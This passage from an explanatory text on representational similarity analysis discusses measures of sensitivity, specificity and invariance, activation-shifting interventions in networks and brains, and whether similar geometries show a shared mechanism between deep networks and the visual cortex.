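| Functionality | Other processes use the response as information about the feature | Interventions, or statistical links with behaviour |

Suppose a brain region has a different, noiseless response to each of our four items, and the items appear equally often. Category varies by 1 bit, and the response reveals it completely, so sensitivity to category is 1/1 = 1. The response varies by 2 bits, only 1 of which is about category, so specificity is 1/2. With category fixed, the response still varies by 1 bit, all of which depends on shape, so its invariance to shape is 1 − 1/1 = 0.

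Sensitivity alone is easy to achieve. A sophisticated decoder can already recover an object's category from early visual areas, and later areas cannot add information about the picture that earlier ones lacked. Specificity to complex features and invariance to simple ones, however, tend to increase along the visual pathway.

Partial correlation corresponds to a conditional version of the first two tests. The information-based measure of conditional sensitivity is I(s; r given n) / H(s given n), which also detects curved relationships that partial correlation can miss.

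The semantic candidate's unique variance is relevant to the same two tests, and the perceptual candidate's is relevant to invariance. In the main worked example, appearance had a unique part of 0.035 and a partial correlation of 0.22. If both measures are sound, the activity is not invariant to appearance, although meaning was the better candidate. A unique part of zero would support invariance less strongly than this result counts against it, because the study might have missed an effect.

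Another reason distance matrices are a poor test of specificity is that researchers usually average the responses to each item before computing distances. Averaging removes variation unrelated to the items, so a candidate could explain most of the variation in the averaged geometry but little of what the neurons do from moment to moment.

Neither partial correlation nor variance partitioning tests functionality, although a match between neural and behavioural distances is some evidence for it. Errors can be better evidence. If a person looks at a rope, reports a snake, and shows the activity that snakes usually evoke, the report may depend on that activity. This would also meet Roskies's requirement that a representation can be wrong.

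Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment with moving images that could be seen as going in either direction. Activity in MT, a brain area that responds to motion, predicted which direction the viewer reported, even though the image had not changed. This is only a correlation, since the decision might influence the activity through feedback, or another area might drive both.

### Changing the activations

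An intervention tests use directly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* describes one for the network that reported an easy and a hard feature:

1. Estimate the activation pattern when a feature is present and when it is absent, and subtract one from the other.
2. Add or subtract a multiple of this difference for each item.
3. Check whether the network changes its answer for that feature, and whether its answer for the other feature stays the same.

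Shifting the activations along the easy feature's direction reversed every answer about that feature without affecting the answers about the hard one. The same test worked for the hard feature unless the shift was extremely large, and smaller shifts were enough because that feature took up less of the variance. The network therefore used both features, which the shares of variance could not have shown.

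A similar test could follow an RSA result in a language model. If a layer's geometry fits topic better than sentence length, a researcher could shift its activations from one topic towards another. The sentences the model generates next should then change topic but stay about the same length. Random shifts of the same size would show how much the output changes under any disturbance.

Interventions on brains are less precise but possible. Pohl and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating neurons tuned to one direction of motion biased reports towards that direction, and stimulating a face-selective region distorted one patient's perception of faces.

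Causal tests cannot find every feature that a system uses. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually use the same methods that favour high-variance features to choose which features to change, so they may never test a weak but important one. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the behaviour, making the tested one look like the only cause.

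A successful intervention does not confirm that the distances themselves matter. Shifting the activations along the meaning direction would change the output of both linear networks with rescaled units, although their geometries differ greatly. This would support the claim that each network uses meaning, but not that meaning matters more than colour.

### Whether similar geometries show a shared mechanism

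When the candidate is a whole network, researchers often want to conclude that the network works like the brain. Philosophers disagree about how far RSA can support this conclusion. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, argues that RSA can support it indirectly, by helping to identify a simplified causal pattern that a network and a brain may share even if their physical parts differ.

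Kieval accepts that the result depends on how researchers simplify the data. In the recordings from Kriegeskorte and colleagues' study of 92 photographs, the separation between faces and bodies almost vanished when the analysis included 10,000 voxels. Researchers have good theoretical reasons to leave out voxels that respond weakly, but those reasons come from outside the analysis.

Roskies argues that because each voxel contains millions of neurons, patterns across voxels can only be proxies for whatever the brain uses, and the representations they reveal are provisional. Roskies still considers them a useful view of the brain's large-scale organisation, and argues that they compare well with evidence psychologists already accept.

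Grujičić and Illari are more doubtful in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*. They argue that explaining a mechanism means identifying its parts and operations and showing which part performs which operation. RSA finds variation that two systems share, but that variation may be irrelevant to recognising objects. Different distance measures can also favour different mechanisms, and researchers seldom give a theoretical reason for their choice.

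Bashivan and colleagues (2019) used a network to design images that would control neurons in macaque V4, an intermediate visual area. This intervention drove some neurons beyond their usual maximum, showing that researchers could use the network to predict and control the neurons' activity. The study did not trace what that activity contributed to recognising objects.

Sexton and Love (2022) replaced the activations in one layer of a network with transformed brain recordings and checked whether the network could still name the objects. Recordings from every visual area they tested worked best in the later layers. They concluded that even early areas carry information about category, although simpler visual properties account for most of the variation there. An analysis based on variance could miss this kind of information. The result shows that the network can use the information, but not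 that the brain uses it in the same way.

Bashivan and colleagues matched V4 to a corresponding stage of their network, consistent with earlier work that paired early areas with early layers and late areas with late ones. Sexton and Love's results conflict with that order. Grujičić and Illari conclude that such work has improved prediction and control but not yet explained how the brain recognises objects. They suggest building networks around an explicit hypothesis about which layer corresponds to which brain area, which would leave researchers less freedom to choose the match afterwards.
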